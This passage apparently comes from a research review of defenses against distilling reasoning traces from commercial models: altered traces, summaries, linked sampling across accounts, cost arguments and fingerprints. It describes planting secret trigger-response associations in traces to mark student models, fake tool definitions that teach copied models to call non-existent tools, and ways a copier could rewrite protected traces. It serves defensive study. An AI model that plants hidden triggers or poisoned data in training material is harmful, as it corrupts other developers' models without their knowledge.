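Javaheri and colleagues argue that a copier can rebuild a useful trace from any text that is informative enough. They raise this objection against summaries, but it applies to altered traces too. They compare these defenses to watermarks in AI-generated text, which often disappear when someone rephrases the text.

Simple rephrasing has not undone these protections so far. When Ma and colleagues ran their rewritten traces through Parrot, an automatic paraphraser, the student did even worse, apparently because Parrot damaged their structure further. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which protects traces by corrupting their style, reports that a stronger paraphraser, DIPPER, also failed to restore the student's performance on GSM8K.

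Both tools mostly replace words and rearrange sentences, so they are poor substitutes for what a serious copier would do. A capable language model could use the altered trace as hints and solve the problem again in a normal order. This should work especially well against PART, which deliberately keeps the content, because the model only has to put each conclusion back after its derivation. Ding and colleagues did not test this attack.

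The earlier experiments in which a weak model expanded summaries into useful traces suggest that such rewriting is feasible, at least for short mathematics problems. An altered trace that is more informative to a reader than a summary should also be more useful to such a model. It could be harder to use than a summary only if it contained misleading steps, which would also mislead customers.

An altered trace therefore probably protects no better than a summary against a copier with a good rewriting model, and may protect less well. The better argument for altered traces is that they give customers more information than summaries do.

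One way around this problem is to leave each response intact. Hartman and colleagues describe a method by Diao and colleagues (2026) that links the random choices a model makes when different accounts ask similar questions. Each customer sees a normal response, but someone who collects responses through many accounts gets less variety than expected. A rewriting model has nothing to repair in any single trace. However, a copier who needs only one good trace per question would lose little.

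### Raising the copier's costs

Defenders can reply that a defense only has to be expensive to break. Ding and colleagues found that students trained on many PART traces did worse than students trained on far fewer original ones, so a copier can't cheaply make up for the defense by collecting more traces.

Libon and colleagues suggest comparing a copier's costs with those of its next-best alternative. This can help the defender, because a copier can already get unaltered traces from open models for free, so a provider would only have to make its own traces less useful than those.

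Extra queries alone do little to deter copiers. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 10,000 questions, so asking four times as many would have cost less than $700. Antidistillation sampling roughly triples the time the provider takes to generate each protected response. A provider that used it for all customers would pay far more than the copier. PART is much cheaper for the provider, but a copier's rewriting model would also be cheap.

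Extra queries matter more when a provider also watches for suspicious accounts, because each query is another chance to notice the copier. A provider could also alter traces only for accounts it suspects, as the September advisory from US agencies recommended doing with answers. Honest customers would then still get the original traces, except those wrongly suspected, who would get worse reasoning without knowing why.

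Anthropic has already used a related method. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which included a feature for adding fake tool definitions to the model's instructions. A student model trained on sessions with these definitions could learn to call tools that do not exist.

### Fingerprints

Other methods let the student learn but leave a mark that the provider can later look for. Allouah and colleagues place antidistillation fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues, 2026) in this group. Li, Tan and colleagues compare fingerprints and watermarks to security cameras, which record a theft without preventing it.

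Ma and colleagues adapted their rewriting method for this purpose. They added a secret association between a trigger and a response to 10% of the traces, then questioned the trained student to see whether it had learned the association. With 20 questions, they detected it in at least 99% of trials for each of three students, with false alarms in at most 2%. Five questions were enough for two of the students, but for the third the detection rate was only 55%. Paraphrasing the traces did not remove the association.

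A mark like this could help settle disputes such as the one over R1, in which OpenAI made accusations without publishing its evidence. But it would not show how much the student had gained from the traces. Ma and colleagues tested students only after fine-tuning, so a mark might not survive the reinforcement learning that a real copier would add. If marked traces spread across the web, a developer who had never copied the provider's model could pick up the mark by accident.
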